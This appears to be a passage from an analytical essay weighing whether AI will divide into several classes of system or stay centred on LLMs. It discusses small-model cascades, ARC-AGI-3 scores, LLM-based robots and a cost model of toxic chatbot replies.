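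Funding reflects what investors hope for, and LeBrun himself predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding." Some researchers have also staked their careers on world models. Louis Castricato left a doctorate on LLMs to found the world-model company Overworld, and told the Associated Press that fundamental LLM research was basically over (*All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). The same article puts investors' commitments to leading LLM developers in the trillions of dollars. AMI's billion is at most about a thousandth of that, so investors as a group are mostly betting on LLMs, with a small hedge in case LeCun is right.

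### Small models in agents

Plurality could also come from small language models. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below ten billion parameters. They argue that an agent makes many narrow, repetitive calls to its language model, for example to fill in a form or choose a command. A company can log these calls, group them by task, and fine-tune a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Running a model with seven billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

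Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could handle 60 percent of the model calls in MetaGPT, an agent system that imitates a software company, 40 percent in the workflow agent Open Operator and 70 percent in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on their judgment of what each agent does and did not test them by replacing the models. They also concede that a large data center may serve one big model to many customers more cheaply than each customer could run several small ones, and they leave that question open.

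Later experiments support a more limited claim, that small models come close to larger ones only on short tasks. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the open model Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 753 search and coding tasks, sorted by how long human experts needed. On tasks that took experts up to six seconds, the smallest version had 87 percent of the largest version's success rate in search and 92 percent in coding. On tasks that took between 12.5 minutes and an hour, those figures fell to 25 and 17 percent. The largest version is itself small by commercial standards, so the gap to a leading model is probably wider.

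Since small models do well on easy tasks, a company can use them first and call a large model only when they fail. If an attempt by the small model costs c, one by the large model costs C, and the small model solves a share s of the tasks, the average cost per task is

c + (1 − s) × C

This is cheaper than always using the large model if c is less than s × C. With a small model that costs a twentieth as much and solves 60 percent of the tasks, the company would save 55 percent.

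Real savings have been smaller. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open-weight models on real software problems. They used the recorded runs to simulate a system that starts with a 30-billion-parameter model and switches to a 355-billion-parameter model if the first fails or takes too long. This reduced the use of graphics processors by 16.4 percent and solved as many problems as the large model alone. Knowing each problem's difficulty in advance would have raised the saving only to 17.9 percent. Users wait longer because the large model has to start each of its problems from scratch, but this matters less if they hand over a task and come back later.

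Alazraki and colleagues saved more by having models compete for each task in an auction. Each model writes a short plan, and software weighs the plan's expected quality against the cost of carrying it out. Cheaper models may then use records of earlier auctions to improve their plans before the software picks a winner. The auction lowered total costs by 35 percent and solved slightly more tasks than the largest model alone.

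These results make it likely that companies will use many models instead of one. But these models all count as LLMs here because they learned to predict tokens from huge amounts of text. For example, a company that divides its work among Qwen3 models of four sizes is still using only one class of AI.

### Work that LLMs have taken over

In several fields, general LLMs have caught up with systems designed for a single kind of task. Mathematics is the most striking example. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of the general model Gemini read the problems in English and solved five, enough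 for a gold medal, within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. In November 2026, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

AlphaProof also contained a language model, but its training procedure was built specifically for formal proofs. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, the general model took over the search for ideas, and the special-purpose part was the proof checker Lean, which is ordinary software and not an AI. This is evidence against the view that LLMs need a different kind of AI to plan for them, at least where a program can identify which attempts failed.

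Programming has also shifted from specialized systems to general-purpose models. DeepMind built AlphaCode in 2022 to solve programming contest problems, and it ranked near the middle of the human contestants. In September 2025, OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models solved all twelve problems of the world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved eleven. In content moderation, LLMs that read a written policy are replacing Perspective API.

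Mathematics and programming suit LLMs well because the problems consist of symbols, the web contains many worked examples, and a computer can check the answers, which lets developers train models on millions of attempts. Predicting weather and protein structures also has clear right answers, but the data isn't text. So far, LLMs seem to take over fastest where people already did the work in writing.

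### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing what LeCun says LLMs lack. The benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan. People can solve all the games, but leading AI models scored under 1 percent when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

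| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to this surrounding software, or harness. But Astra scored 62.7 with the standard setup and 99.9 with the adapted one, so the adapted harness accounts for about 37 points. It preserves reasoning that the model itself produced and doesn't add a second AI to do the planning.

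Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize found that it turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. An LLM thus built a world model out of text and used it to plan, which is considerable evidence against assigning language to LLMs and planning to other components.

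LeCun can reply that these games proceed in discrete turns, and Dina reports that he already accepts that LLMs are skilled with sequences of symbols. Nothing in the games resembles carrying a full glass across a room. That reply is fair, but it narrows the prediction to LLMs needing a separate planner for continuous physical movement, not for planning in general.

Specialized systems also still compete on this benchmark. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a team from Tufa Labs won the annual contest with an open-source, offline system that scored 72.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3. This is slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard setup, though the games and conditions may have differed. In the contest on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best score rose from 24.03 to 91.25 percent in a year. That contest's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, came second on ARC-AGI-3, 1.4 points behind,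 according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The same general approach can evidently do well on both kinds of puzzle, but these teams built their systems for a known contest, whereas OpenAI sells Astra for almost any use.

### When a robot contains an LLM

Many robot developers now start from models trained on web text and images, although robots are LeCun's favorite example of what LLMs cannot do. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, output a robot arm's movements as tokens, much as a chatbot outputs words, with each movement rounded to one of 256 steps. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence built its π0 model by combining a three-billion-parameter model trained on web images and text with a smaller part that produces the next 50 motor commands together. A smaller version without the web-trained model performed worse,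 although its size may explain some of the difference.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, uses two models, both derived from Gemini. One reasons in text to plan a task such as sorting rubbish, looking up the local recycling rules if necessary, and the other moves the robot. The system has separate components, as on LeCun's slides, but a language-based model does the planning, which he wants to assign to a different kind of component.

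Waymo described a mixed design in December 2025. One part of its software quickly combines data from the car's sensors. Another, which Waymo trained using Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. Both feed into a component that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. Waymo is therefore still evidence for specialized systems, but no longer evidence that such systems can work without anything learned by a language model.

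World models can contain LLMs. In November 2026 a university in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which takes an opening scene and a written description of an action and predicts the result as video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that the university's president, Eric Xing, contrasted PAN 2 with language models, which he said have knowledge but not practical skill, like someone who has only read about swimming. But the first PAN, from 2025, used an LLM as its core to predict how a scene would change. V-JEPA 2 learned to predict the world from video without text, so it is a clearer example of a separate class.

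It is hard to say where in this range a system stops being an LLM. RT-2 still predicts tokens with a network trained on large amounts of text, so it fits the usual definition fairly well. Most of π0 comes from a language model, but the part that moves the arm does not work like one. Calling π0 an LLM would exaggerate the role of language, but it is not wholly different from one, since much of its knowledge came from the language model.

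What a system is called matters less to the safety argument than which problems it inherits. Premise 1, that models learn toxic language from their training text, applies to any part that learned from the web, even if the finished robot never speaks. A π0 robot arm could therefore inherit a prejudice from web text, perhaps by misjudging what someone is doing because of how they look. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors applies only to parts that produce output one token at a time, so it does not describe how the arm moves. A home robot that talks would have the problems of a chatbot as well as those of a machine with moving parts.

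### From toxicity to plurality

Even if toxic output can't be patched out of LLMs, it doesn't follow that they will end up as only one class of AI among several, as some versions of the case for redesign infer. Weather services chose GenCast because a model trained on weather records produces better forecasts than an LLM does, not because of toxic output.

Toxicity can tip the choice when other differences are small or the harm is great. A company that compares two systems for answering customers might estimate the cost of each reply as

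price + P(error) × cost of an error + P(toxic) × cost of a toxic reply

Suppose a company loses 1 dollar each time its chatbot gives a wrong or useless answer. An LLM costs 1 cent a reply, makes such a mistake in 2 percent of replies, and insults a customer once in 100,000 replies. A system with prewritten answers costs 0.1 cents a reply and never insults anyone, but its answers are wrong or useless 10 percent of the time. Counting mistakes but not insults, the LLM costs 3 cents a reply and the other system 10.1 cents. The company would switch to prewritten answers only if each insult cost it more than 7,100 dollars. An insult seems unlikely to cost an online shop that much, but it might cost the maker of a talking toy more. Toxicity can therefore make LLMs unsuitable for some uses, but it does not determine how AI as a whole divides into different kinds of system.

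Using several classes of AI would not make chatbots safe either. If other systems drove every car and designed every drug, people would still ask LLMs for advice and jokes, and the rate of toxic replies would stay the same. Dividing the work among several language models could raise that rate. Suppose a small model answers 80 percent of messages and is ten times as likely to write something toxic as the large model that answers the rest. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 = 8.2 times the large model's rate. Fine-tuning each small model for its own task adds another risk, because even training on harmless material such as school mathematics can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

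One safety advantage of having several classes of AI is that systems trained on different data are less likely to fail together. If chatbots, robots and cars all derive from the same few models, a flaw in one of those models could appear in all of them at once, and a guard model derived from the flawed model might not detect the problem. AlphaFold and GenCast, although they share some methods with LLMs, learned from different data. But a weather model cannot check a chatbot's replies for offensive content, so this independence protects the overall supply of AI services more than the person reading a particular reply.
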